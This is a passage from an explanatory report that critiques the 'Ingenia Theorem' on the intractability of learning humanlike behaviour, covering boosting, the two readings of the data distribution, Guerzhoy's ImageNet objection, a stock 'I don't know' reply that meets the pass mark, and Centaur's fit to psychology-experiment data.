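Schapire's original method shows even more clearly how reweighting the data can substitute for independent errors. It trains one predictor on the original data, a second on a mix of examples that the first gets right half the time, and a third only on examples where the first two disagree. The three then take a majority vote. If each predictor has an error rate of at most *a* on its own training distribution, the majority has an error rate of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³, which is the error rate of a majority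 vote among three predictors that err independently at rate *a*.

One round of this raises an accuracy of 51% only to 51.5%, but the process can be repeated, with each new predictor built from three predictors of the previous level. After 12 levels the accuracy is above 99.9%, and the final program contains up to 3¹², or 531,441, of the original predictors.

Boosting is efficient as long as the initial advantage is non-negligible. In the version of the theorem in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026), the running time is polynomial in the weak learner's own running time, in 1 divided by its advantage, and in 1 divided by the final error rate. The increase in data is also moderate. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) shows that going from an advantage of γ to an accuracy of 99% multiplies the number of examples by at most a constant times 1/γ, so a learner that starts at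 51% needs at most on the order of 100 times as many.

Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose there are a million equally common strings whose labels are unrelated to each other. A learner that memorises 20,000 labels and guesses the rest is right 51% of the time, but to reach 99% it has to memorise 980,000.

### How much of the concession is left

Boosting depends on the weak learner's guarantee holding for every distribution, because each reweighting creates a new distribution. The all-distributions reading of the Ingenia Theorem provides this guarantee as long as the new distributions are easy to sample from. They are, because the booster can draw examples from the original source and discard some of them. Finding an example that the first predictor gets wrong could take a long time only if that predictor is already very accurate, and Schapire's method checks for this.

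AI-by-Learning also guarantees that some program within the size limit beats chance. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, this remains true after any reweighting, because boosting changes how often each string appears but not its label. A program that predicts every label correctly therefore continues to do so.

On this reading, a method that reached 50.1% on every distribution would also give Dr. Ingenia a way to reach 99%, if she had enough memory for the larger program. Van Rooij and colleagues present the low pass mark as a large concession to her, but requiring her to meet it on every distribution removes most of that concession. Her method must reach 50.1% even on data with the easy cases removed, so the standard is more demanding than it sounds if one imagines ordinary data, which includes easy cases.

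Schapire also states his theorem in the negative. If no efficient learner can reach 99.9% accuracy on a class, then every efficient learner will fail to do even slightly better than guessing on some distribution. The theorem doesn't identify that distribution or imply that it resembles anything a learner would meet in practice.

### More than two behaviours

The equivalence can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Schapire considers a rule with the values 0, 1 and 2, where it is easy to tell when the value is 2 but hard to tell 0 from 1. A program that recognises every 2 and otherwise tosses a coin between 0 and 1 is right at least half the time on any distribution, while random guessing among the three answers is right only a third of the time. Boosting cannot make this program accurate, because its advantage over chance comes entirely from telling 2 from the other values.

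Schapire's remedy is to require weak learners to be right slightly more than half the time, however many answers there are. The better-than-chance standard lacks this requirement. With eight behaviours, two of them humanlike, its pass mark can be 25.25%, and Schapire's theorem does not guarantee that such a learner can be made more accurate.

This is less of a loophole than it seems if the learner has to solve every version of AI-by-Learning. One version has only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so the learner would also have to tell those apart. Dr. Ingenia could use that ability to predict longer behaviours one bit at a time. If a behaviour has 30 bits and she gets each bit right 99.97% of the time, she gets the whole behaviour right at least 99.1% of the time.

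However, this works only if each situation has one correct behaviour. When people may respond in several ways, the same bit can be 0 in one acceptable reply and 1 in another, and combining bits from different replies may produce nonsense. So for realistic repertoires, a low pass mark may still make the learner's task easier, even on the all-distributions reading.

### The size of the vote

Boosting also produces longer programs. The usual guarantee for AdaBoost is that about 23,000 rounds, each adding one predictor, are enough to raise accuracy on the training examples from 51% to 99%. If each predictor is one megabyte, the final program is about 23 gigabytes. *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (Freund, 1990) gives a method that combines the smallest possible number of predictors, but that number is still in the thousands here. If the length limit K is one megabyte, the accurate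 program is far too long to count as a solution to AI-by-Learning.

Schapire gives an example in which a restriction on the learned program makes accuracy much harder than beating chance. The hidden rule is a list of at most k alternatives, each a set of conditions, such as "A and B, or C and not D". The learner must return a rule of the same form. A simple polynomial-time method does slightly better than chance, but high accuracy is infeasible even for k = 2, under a standard assumption closely related to P ≠ NP. Boosting does not help, because a vote among many such rules generally does not have the required form.

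Under Schapire's theorem, the learner may return any program that runs in polynomial time, whereas AI-by-Learning limits the program's length. Hirahara's theorem allows programs somewhat longer than K, but whether a boosted vote is short enough depends on the initial advantage, because the number of AdaBoost rounds grows as 1 divided by the square of the advantage. With a constant advantage of one percentage point, 23,000 rounds are enough for every n. Hirahara's extra factor eventually exceeds any constant, but it grows so slowly that, even if the constant c in its exponent is 1, it does not reach 23,000 until n is about four quadrillion (using natural logarithms).

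If the advantage is 1/n, the vote needs about 2.3n² predictors. Hirahara's factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so it is too small to allow for that many. Boosting therefore cannot show that learning to beat chance by 1/n within the size limit is as hard as learning accurately within Hirahara's larger limit. The Ingenia Theorem does not need boosting to show this, because Hirahara's result applies directly to the low pass mark. But because boosting cannot show it, the low pass mark remains a concession when K is strict and the required advantage shrinks as n grows. The concession is much smaller for an engineer who can buy more memory.

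### When one distribution is enough

On a single distribution, a class of functions can be weakly learnable without being strongly learnable. The standard example is the class of monotone Boolean functions, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. A scholarship rule based on n yes-or-no criteria is monotone if meeting an extra criterion never disqualifies an applicant. Suppose every combination of criteria is equally common and the learner has to work out the rule from past decisions.

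A very crude method does slightly better than chance. Blum, Burch and Langford (1998), in *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, proved that choosing among three predictions is enough: everyone gets the award, nobody does, or those who meet more than half the criteria do. The learner only has to estimate what share of applicants succeed, without looking at which criteria the successful ones met. If the share is far enough from 50%, it predicts the more common outcome for everyone. Otherwise, it uses the third prediction.

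With n criteria, this method is right at least 1/2 + 0.04/√n of the time. For 100 criteria, that is 50.4%, and about 2.3 million past decisions are enough to reach it with 99% confidence. The majority prediction works because applicants who meet more criteria are at least as likely to succeed, and a theorem in combinatorics sets a minimum for how fast their chances rise.

In *Lecture 19*, Rubinfeld and Xia (2026) give a simpler argument for a smaller advantage. If fewer than a quarter or more than three-quarters of the possible applicants succeed, predicting the same outcome for everyone is right at least 75% of the time. Otherwise, at least 2ⁿ/16 pairs of applicants differ in one criterion and in the outcome. Some criterion accounts for at least 1/n of these pairs, and a prediction based on that criterion alone is right at least 1/2 + 1/(16n) of the time.

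Blum and colleagues also proved that no learner that asks polynomially many questions can guarantee an accuracy above 1/2 plus a constant times (log n)/√n. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and can choose which applicants to ask about. As n grows, the best accuracy such a learner can guarantee falls towards 50%.

The proof uses rules that give the award to anyone who meets every criterion in at least one of many randomly chosen sets. With 1,000 criteria and a million questions, each set contains about 31 criteria, so a random applicant has a one in three billion chance of meeting all the criteria in a given set. Even if every question revealed one of the sets, the chance that the next applicant would meet all the criteria in any of the revealed sets is at most 1 in 3,000. The learner therefore has almost nothing to use except the number of criteria the applicant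 meets.

*KKL, Kruskal–Katona, and Monotone Nets* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2013) showed that adding the n predictions that each use a single criterion to the three simple ones gives an advantage proportional to (log n)/√n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Learners can reach a fixed accuracy such as 99%, but the known methods take far longer. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (De and Servedio, 2019) cites an algorithm whose running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of √n. If the multiple is 1, the algorithm takes roughly 10²⁰ steps for 100 criteria.

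The random rules in the lower bound are too complicated for any polynomial-size program to compute, so they would not satisfy AI-by-Learning's guarantee for a realistic K. In *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions*, Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues (2009) found a similar gap for rules that small circuits can compute. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then there are small monotone circuits that no polynomial-time learner can predict even 51% of the time once n is large enough.

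De and Servedio found a similar gap beyond strings of bits, for convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) when points come from a bell-shaped distribution in n dimensions. If the shape is symmetric about the centre, a learner can get an advantage proportional to 1/√n by choosing among three guesses: no points are inside the shape, all points are, or only those within a fixed distance of the centre are. No polynomial-time learner can do much better.

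### Why boosting fails there

Boosting cannot improve the scholarship predictor, because the predictor's guarantee applies only when all combinations of criteria are equally common. If every applicant instead meets exactly half the criteria, no applicant meets all of another's criteria and more, so any pattern of awards is compatible with a monotone rule. With 20 criteria, there are 184,756 ways to meet exactly half, and knowing the decisions for some of them doesn't help predict the others. The majority prediction is useless here because it is the same for every applicant.

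Some forms of boosting work on a single distribution. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) describes one that changes the labels of the examples but not the distribution of inputs. The weak learner must then handle the altered labels, even when no rule in its class fits them perfectly. The scholarship predictor is not guaranteed to do so, because the relabelled decisions may no longer follow a monotone rule.

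A learner that has to imitate people only in the situations they actually meet could beat chance by answering greetings with "hello" and otherwise guessing. Boosting would then train it on data in which greetings counted for much less. If the standard applies only to the situations people actually meet, nothing guarantees that the learner would still beat chance on that data. Beating chance could therefore be much easier than imitating human behaviour faithfully.

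## Image classification: applying the same proof to a solved task

Computers have already learned to classify photographs from human examples. People sorted the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog or types of vehicle. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the 2024 proof would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then seem to show that no practical method can learn to classify these pictures.

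Guerzhoy released this objection as a preprint in 2024. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the Ingenia Theorem had appeared, published a version of the objection in 2026. As of December 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### What the proof would imply about ImageNet

In AI-by-Learning's terms, each picture is a situation and its label is the humanlike behaviour. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, so n is about 1.2 million. With one correct label out of 1,000, chance level is 0.1%, and an advantage of 1/n raises the pass mark only to about 0.10008%.

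Learned programs do far better than that. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described a neural network that chose the correct label for 62.5% of the pictures in a test set. In 2022, a Google model called CoCa reached 91%.

These results also cast doubt on the 2024 paper's conclusion about existing AI systems. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that every such system came from either a tractable procedure or a longer one that somebody stopped early. They conclude that none can have solved an intractable problem, so all must fall below the better-than-chance standard. By the same reasoning, no ImageNet classifier could do noticeably better than 0.1% accuracy. The mistake is to assume that a method that fails on some distributions must fail on this one.

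Guerzhoy lists three possible explanations for the clash. The paper's formal definition may not capture what it means for a task to be intractable, the proof may have a flaw, or engineers may have succeeded at ImageNet even though it is intractable. He considers the last possibility remote. To set it aside, he adds the certainly tractable task of deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

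This task is easy for pictures of any size. A learner can work out the average brightness of each example and put its cut-off halfway between the brightest picture labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "bright". After 1,000 examples, it will misclassify on average at most 0.2% of new pictures from the same source.

The 2024 proof would apply to this task too. The learner would receive strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, whose labels have nothing to do with brightness, and would do no better than guessing. But that failure would be no evidence that the learner cannot tell dark pictures from bright ones.

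Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is too narrow for a fair comparison. They distinguish specialised systems, such as chess programs, from general human capacities such as perception and language, which can handle an unlimited range of situations. They also accept that learning may be feasible when situations are trivially simple.

However, the proof does not use this distinction. Its hard cases have only two possible behaviours, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and n is 1.2 million for a picture, far larger than the roughly 20,000 for a page of text. Human vision may well be much harder to learn than ImageNet, but proving that would require some fact about human vision.

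### Two meanings of 𝒟

Guerzhoy traces the problem to the symbol 𝒟. It stands for the human distribution in Dr. Ingenia's story but for any efficiently sampleable distribution in the proof, so the theorem's meaning depends on which definition is used.

| | Human-distribution reading | All-distributions reading |
|---|---|---|
| Where the method must succeed | On the situations people meet and what they do in them | On every efficiently sampleable distribution |
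| Does the proof work? | No, because the method may fail on the puzzle | Yes |
| What the theorem would mean | Nobody can feasibly learn humanlike behaviour from data | No feasible method can learn from every source of data |

Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if the theorem is read as covering all distributions. But he objects that the problem is then to learn any efficiently computable function from examples, so "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for it. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some of these functions are probably unlearnable, though the earlier results rest on stronger assumptions than Hirahara's. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, again describes the theorem as a proof that unlearnable functions exist, which does not establish that human-level language is one of them.

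He compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles. The general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions, known as SAT, is NP-hard. But a computer can quickly solve 2-SAT, the special case in which every condition mentions only two variables, as in "A or B", even when there are millions of variables in total. If the solver supposes that A is false, B has to be true, which may settle C, and so on until the values either fit or contradict each other. If they contradict each other, the solver tries A as true.

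Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown whether the structure of human behaviour makes it easy or hard to learn, and he does not claim that it resembles the easy puzzles. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

Learning methods succeed in practice partly because they make assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit their data. The 2012 network was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This helps with photographs, where an ear looks much the same on the left as on the right, but would be little use for decoding encrypted strings. A method that only has to imitate people can rely on such assumptions, while one that has to succeed on every distribution cannot. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human behaviour would have to deal with this possibility.

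A method that made the most extreme assumption would ignore the samples and print a finished humanlike program. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but van Rooij and colleagues grant that human behaviour comes from a computational process, so one exists. They also let Dr. Ingenia use any method she likes. If the program fits within the size limit, this method solves the human-distribution version of AI-by-Learning almost instantly.

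That version of the problem is therefore tractable in the strict sense for large enough K, because tractability requires only that a suitable algorithm exist, even if nobody ever finds it. NP-hardness becomes informative when one method has to handle many different cases, as in the all-distributions reading. People would still have to find a method that works, which is a separate, practical difficulty that anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to overcome.

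Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. If a physical process on Earth produced human-level language, and if P ≠ NP makes it intractable to produce beings capable of it, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. His argument counts against the 2024 paper's broader statement that creating humanlike cognition is intrinsically intractable, whatever the method, but it does not refute the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

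### The restriction to efficient sampling

Van Rooij and colleagues can point out that their appendix openly states the stronger requirement. According to Guerzhoy, the requirement that 𝒟 be efficiently sampleable is also presented as significant, both in the paper and in a post by van Rooij on X.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls a distribution sampleable if some algorithm can turn uniformly random bits into outputs that follow it. The human distribution should be sampleable if human thinking is a reasonably fast computation. Requiring distributions to be sampleable therefore excludes some unrealistic sources of data without excluding people.

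*Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn if the learner must succeed on every distribution, but only polynomially many if it just has to succeed on sampleable ones. The proofs use sets whose members are easy to recognise but extremely hard to generate. The Ingenia Theorem does not rely on data from such a set. If it did, it would have little bearing on engineering, because no efficient process could produce the data.

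But many sampleable distributions have nothing to do with people. Hirahara's puzzle is one, since a computer can quickly pick a secret bit, split it into shares and encrypt them. Guerzhoy notes that the restriction even allows sources that often produce ungrammatical strings of a kind people rarely write. Pictures labelled by brightness also come from a sampleable distribution, and they are easy to learn from. So human behaviour being sampleable is no evidence that it is hard to learn.

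### Why a lower pass mark does not help

The 2024 paper lowers the performance required of Dr. Ingenia's program, but on the all-distributions reading it also greatly widens the range of data her method must handle. Suppose a university stops requiring 90% in French and instead requires 51% on a true-or-false test in every subject ever taught. An excellent student of French could now fail despite the lower pass mark. This is why Guerzhoy denies that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

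*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a simple theorem about the same kind of trade-off. An AI system's lowest average score across all possible mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst task. For example, a system that scores 95% on conversation and 10% on code-breaking averages 52.5% on an even mix, but only 10% on a mix that is all code-breaking. The paper concludes that any coherent claim about AGI must specify the distribution of tasks or at least restrict which distributions are possible.

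AI-by-Learning is less strict in one way, because the method may produce a different program for each distribution. But the method must still succeed on the hardest distribution, which may be a cryptographic puzzle that Dr. Ingenia has no reason to care about.

The word "humanlike" has no effect on the proof either. For each situation, the set of humanlike behaviours, B_s, contains whatever the source 𝒟 may produce there. If 𝒟 labels pictures by brightness, "dark" is the humanlike response to a dark picture. If 𝒟 is Hirahara's puzzle, the humanlike response is the secret bit. Raising the pass mark from 25.25% to 99% would require a closer match to 𝒟, but would still not require 𝒟 to be human.

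The second premise of the argument from the theorem to humanlike AI was that no tractable method reliably produces a program that meets the better-than-chance standard. On the all-distributions reading, the theorem supports only the weaker claim that no tractable method does so for every sampleable distribution. An engineer who wants to imitate people can accept this claim and keep trying, since she needs a method for only one distribution. The conclusion therefore no longer follows, although every humanlike program may well beat chance, as the first premise requires.

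### Hard tasks within human behaviour

One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues say that people can, in principle, carry out any computation with pen and paper. Some of what people do might therefore be as unpredictable as a cryptographic puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts that this argument works.

Guerzhoy gives cryptographic hash functions as an example of a mechanism that could make behaviour unlearnable. Such a function scrambles a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. But the hash functions in common use are public. If a person computes one by hand and the training data include its code, a learner can copy the code and predict every output. Guerzhoy suspects the same is true of most complex procedures people carry out, because they probably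 correspond to existing computer code.

Guerzhoy also points out that people have limited working memory and have to write down intermediate steps. If the data include these steps, learning may become much easier. For example, a learner that sees every carried digit in a long multiplication can learn the procedure one step at a time, instead of having to work it all out at once from only the question and the answer. Leaving out the steps makes the task harder, but Guerzhoy thinks it may also make it unnatural.

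Guerzhoy's clearest example of an unnatural task is the one-time pad, a secret list of random bits as long as the message. The sender encrypts the message by flipping its bits wherever the pad has a 1. Without the pad, every possible encrypted text is equally likely, so no learner can predict what the sender will write. He regards this as obvious and uninteresting, since withholding the right information can make any learning problem impossible.

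Idealisation (e) in the 2024 problem guarantees that some program can pass, which excludes cases like the one-time pad. If the sender uses a new pad for every message, no program can predict the encrypted text better than chance, however much computing power it has.

A short secret key would fit better. Suppose the sender uses the key to generate a fresh pad for each numbered message. A small program containing the key could then predict every encrypted text, but if the cipher is secure, a learner without the key could not feasibly find that program. Computational Complexity describes a related result about generators that produce random-looking strings from short keys. Under certain technical conditions, any efficient model that predicts such strings at least as well as a uniform guess must be essentially the same as a uniform guess. This kind of repair would require a cryptographic assumption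 stronger than P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy says that anyone who proposes such a repair must also explain why the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

The low pass mark makes the repair even harder, because the better-than-chance standard averages over all situations. In the example where chance level is 25% and the pass mark is 25.25%, people could behave unpredictably in nine situations out of ten, and a program that guessed in all of those would still pass by scoring 27.5% in the rest. If the pass mark were 99.5%, 1% of situations being unlearnable would be enough to make passing impossible, since a program that guessed in those and was perfect everywhere else would score only 99.25%. An impossibility proof based on a few hard human tasks therefore needs a much higher standard than the one van Rooij and colleagues chose.

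## A program that always gives the same reply

The better-than-chance standard averages over everything people do, so a program can pass by doing well in the easiest situations, even if it fails in all the others. In the extreme case, the program ignores the situation and always gives the same reply. Under plausible assumptions this program passes, which is a problem for the claim that no practical method can produce a passing program from human data.

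### The stock reply passes

The calculation below is original to this report, and its figures are assumptions. Suppose that behaviours are strings of 100 bits, just long enough for the 12 characters of "I don't know" at eight bits each. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), suppose that 1,000 are humanlike in each situation. Situations are 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text), the required advantage is 1/n, and "I don't know" is a reply people could give in 1% of situations.

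- Chance level: 1,000/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁸
- Pass mark: 8 × 10⁻²⁸ + 1/1,000 ≈ 0.1%
- Score of a program that always answers "I don't know": 1%

The program scores ten times the pass mark. A random guesser making a billion attempts per second would take about 40 billion years, on average, to produce one humanlike reply.

The standard concerns what happens as n grows, so the example works only if the 1% does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If it stays at 1%, the program passes for every n above 100. If it falls in proportion to 1/n², the program stops passing at n = 10,000, but it would pass at any realistic n if the required advantage were 1/n² instead of 1/n. The program fails if the required advantage is a constant two percentage points, which also counts as non-negligible.

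A learning method can produce this program without looking at any data. The method succeeds on every run, which is more than the theorem requires, and the program is short enough for any realistic size limit. Van Rooij and colleagues say they exclude trivial classes of algorithms by requiring a programming language that can express at least logical circuits or something similar, but a language that can express every logical circuit can also express one whose output never changes.

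Engineers have built something close to this program by accident. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply was "I don't know" whether the question was about its name, its age or what it was doing. Characters say the phrase, alone or within a longer sentence, in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data, but they could presumably say it in many more situations. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) reports that reasonable baseline models preferred "I don't know" to the actual human reply most of the time, though better training settings cut this to less than 5%.

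### Uniform guessing is a poor baseline

The stock reply does well because the standard compares it with a guesser that picks at random from all 10³⁰ strings, nearly all of them gibberish. People's replies fall mostly within a tiny fraction of these strings, so any program that gives one common reply will beat this guesser by an enormous factor.

The best score that any single fixed reply can achieve is a more informative baseline than uniform guessing. Suppose people answer "no" to 90% of the questions in a yes-or-no test. A program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, which is 40 percentage points above uniform guessing but no better than this baseline.

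Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to measure agreement between two raters, makes a similar correction:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two raters agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them independently. For the program that always says "no", both are 90%, so κ is 0, as it is for any program with only one reply, however common that reply is among people. A program that says "no" 90% of the time and agrees with people on 95% of questions has a pₑ of 82% and a κ of about 0.72.

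Van Rooij and colleagues could have used the most-common-answer baseline without damaging their proof. In the chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no short program does noticeably better than 50%. This includes the programs that always answer 0 or always answer 1, so the two labels must be almost equally common, and the most-common-answer baseline is also close to 50%. If one label is clearly more common, the chance case is ruled out and the solver can answer "perfect" straight away.

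The stricter baseline would exclude the stock reply but little else. If thanks made up 0.5% of situations, a program that replies "you're welcome" to thanks and "I don't know" otherwise would beat the baseline by half a percentage point and pass.

Work on boosting suggests a more demanding comparison. When there are more than two labels, slightly beating uniform guessing may not be enough for boosting, so *Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner a shortlist of labels for each example. If the shortlists contain the correct labels, the learner must do better than guessing from them, however short they are. With two replies on each list, it must be right more than half the time, and a program that always says "I don't know" would fall far short of that.

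### Common and rare replies count the same

The standard depends only on whether a reply belongs to B_s, the set of behaviours people may show in a situation. How often people choose the reply makes no difference, so a program that always picks the rarest human response gets a perfect score.

Accepting several replies does avoid a common mistake in AI benchmarks, many of which allow only one correct answer per question even when people disagree. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) put questions from nine such benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. When the task was to judge whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Judged against the official answers, people would not count as humanlike, but they always score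 100% under the 2024 definition.

Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of a system's answers with that of people's answers. One measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Another measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the reply a person actually chose. Lower log loss is better, and it is infinite if the program gives zero probability to a reply that some people choose.

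Suppose a host offers guests a hot drink, and 70% ask for coffee, 29% for tea and 1% for hot water. All four programs in the table always give a humanlike reply.

| Program's reply | Humanlike replies | Total variation distance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hot water | 100% | 0.99 | infinite |
| Always coffee | 100% | 0.30 | infinite |
| Each drink equally often | 100% | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Same proportions as people | 100% | 0 | 0.65 |

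Language models have done much worse on tests of this kind than a membership test would suggest. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had 45 models predict how groups of people answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. It used a scale based on total variation distance, on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. A program that always asked for hot water would score −170. Under the 2024 definition, every option that some participant chose would count as humanlike, so even the worst of these models might have scored close to 100%.

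A program can match the proportions of human replies without behaving like a person. Ying and colleagues mention a famous photograph of a dress whose colours people see differently, though each person is quite sure of their own answer. A program that named the colours at random in the right proportions would match the population but could contradict itself if asked twice.

### What an average can hide

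A program that always replies "I don't know" fails every time someone asks its name. The better-than-chance standard cannot distinguish such consistent failures on particular questions from occasional errors spread evenly across all inputs.

The same is true of much better programs. If emergencies make up one situation in a thousand, a program that answers every emergency call with "I don't know" but is otherwise perfect scores at least 99.9%. Scoring each kind of situation separately would expose the failure.

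Counting errors instead of averaging them can mislead in the other direction. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". With n = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations. If all were equally common, a program that was right 99.9% of the time would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁸ of them, and the stock reply would be right in about 10²⁹⁹.

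The authors also argue that rigorous tests reveal qualitative differences between AI systems and people. These differences show that a system scores below 100%, but they are not evidence that it scores below 0.1%, as it would have to in this example to fail the standard.

### Easy on human data, hard on arbitrary data

Van Rooij and colleagues can accept most of these criticisms because they need the standard only as a necessary condition for being humanlike. Stricter measures would not help engineers. For example, a program within a total variation distance of 0.3 of people in every situation gives humanlike replies at least 70% of the time, so it also passes the better-than-chance standard.

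But the stock reply counts against the premise that no tractable method reliably produces a program that passes. On the human-distribution reading, a method that always prints the stock-reply program reliably produces a passing program when the required advantage is 1/n. Anyone can write the stock-reply program, unlike a finished humanlike program, so it is easy to do slightly better than chance at imitating people. Reaching a constant advantage, such as 40 percentage points, might still be hard, but the 2024 proof gives no reason to think so when the data come from people.

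On the all-distributions reading, the task is hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the only possible stock replies are 0 and 1, and neither does better than chance in the hard cases. Brukhim and colleagues show that this reading is demanding even when there are many possible labels. If each example has one correct label, a learner that beats uniform guessing by γ on every distribution can be used to narrow the possible labels for each example to about 1/γ. An advantage of 0.001 would narrow 10³⁰ strings to about 1,000, and no stock reply carries enough information to do that.

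The proof therefore has a problem with either choice of data source. If the data come from people, the lowest pass marks are trivial to reach, so the difficulty must come from somewhere else. Learning is hard if the data can come from any efficiently sampleable source, but Guerzhoy objects that the difficulty then no longer concerns human behaviour in particular.

### Counting only context-specific replies

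One possible solution is to encode behaviours so that no single string is humanlike in many situations. Saying "I don't know" about a stranger's age and saying it about tomorrow's weather would then be two different behaviours. Van Rooij and colleagues write that they can use binary strings without loss of generality, but the choice of encoding determines whether a program that always gives the same reply meets the better-than-chance standard.

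The encoding excludes every stock reply only if no string is humanlike in a share of situations as large as chance level plus ε(n). This is possible in principle, because each stock reply would score exactly chance level if all strings were humanlike equally often. However, a slightly longer program that copied the topic from the question and attached "I don't know" to it would pass just as easily.

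The authors could instead remove generic replies from B_s altogether. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) suggests a criterion: since "I don't know" can follow almost any question, it is hard to guess the question from the reply. Li and colleagues had used the same idea to make their chatbot less dull. In its simplest form, their method ranks a reply T to a message S by

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

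This method compares how likely a reply is after a given message with how likely it is in general. If "I don't know" has a probability of 5% after "How old are you?" and 5% overall, it scores 0. If "twenty-five" has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.01% overall, it scores about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and ranks higher. The method produced more varied replies, but Li and colleagues had to weaken the penalty on generally likely replies because it also discouraged ordinary fluent sentences and led to ungrammatical ones.

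Removing generic replies would bring people's scores below 100%, since they sometimes say "I don't know". But someone who gave generic replies a fifth of the time would still score 80%, far above the pass mark.

The larger difficulty is that the new encoding would need a new proof that no practical method can find any program that beats chance on it, including programs that recognise a few keywords or do simple sums. Guerzhoy says this proof would need a rigorous mathematical definition of the human distribution, though he allows that researchers could perhaps check the connection empirically.

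The low threshold is again a problem for the proof. With n = 1,000 and a required advantage of 1/n, one easily learned pattern covering slightly more than a thousandth of all situations would be enough to refute the claim. Such a pattern would no longer be enough if the required advantage were, say, 50 percentage points, but that figure would then need a justification.

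## Centaur: a model trained on recorded human choices

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard" in their theorem, and that AI will remain "off by light-years" however much it improves. This claim is about how particular programs behave, so it needs evidence from those programs. Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, provides a good deal of that evidence.

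### Why the theorem cannot show that existing systems fail

As the ImageNet classifiers show, a training method that would fail on Hirahara's puzzle can still do well on the data it was built for, which may come from people. The theorem also concerns training methods, whereas an existing AI system is a single program. A method that succeeds too rarely to meet the theorem's standard can still produce one successful program.

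In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) draw a milder conclusion from the theorem. They reason that because language models learned efficiently from observations, the models must fail to respond like people on some inputs. Such inputs probably exist, but the theorem does not imply this for any particular model either. A program that fails on some inputs can also easily meet a standard that averages over all of them.

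### How Centaur learned

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They gathered data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed each experiment into ordinary English. The dataset, Psych-101, presents each participant's session as one text, with the instructions followed by every choice and its outcome in order.

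They then fine-tuned Llama, continuing its training on the new data. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

In AI-by-Learning's terms, the situation is all the text up to a choice, and the behaviour is the choice. Psych-101 is close to Dr. Ingenia's ideal data because it records who responded, what they responded to, and where each response begins and ends. The situations can also be long, since a session can contain roughly 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). At four characters per token, that is about a million bits, nearly as much as an ImageNet picture.

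### Scores against guessing and against rival models

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. They scored its predictions by log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the participant's actual choice. Over 992,867 responses, Centaur scored 0.44. The Llama model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.58, and a collection of established cognitive models, each built for particular kinds of experiment, scored 0.56.

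A random guesser choosing among k options gives each a probability of 1/k, so its log loss is ln k. The table lists this figure alongside some of the scores from the preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), where lower scores are better.

| Task | Options | Random guess | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
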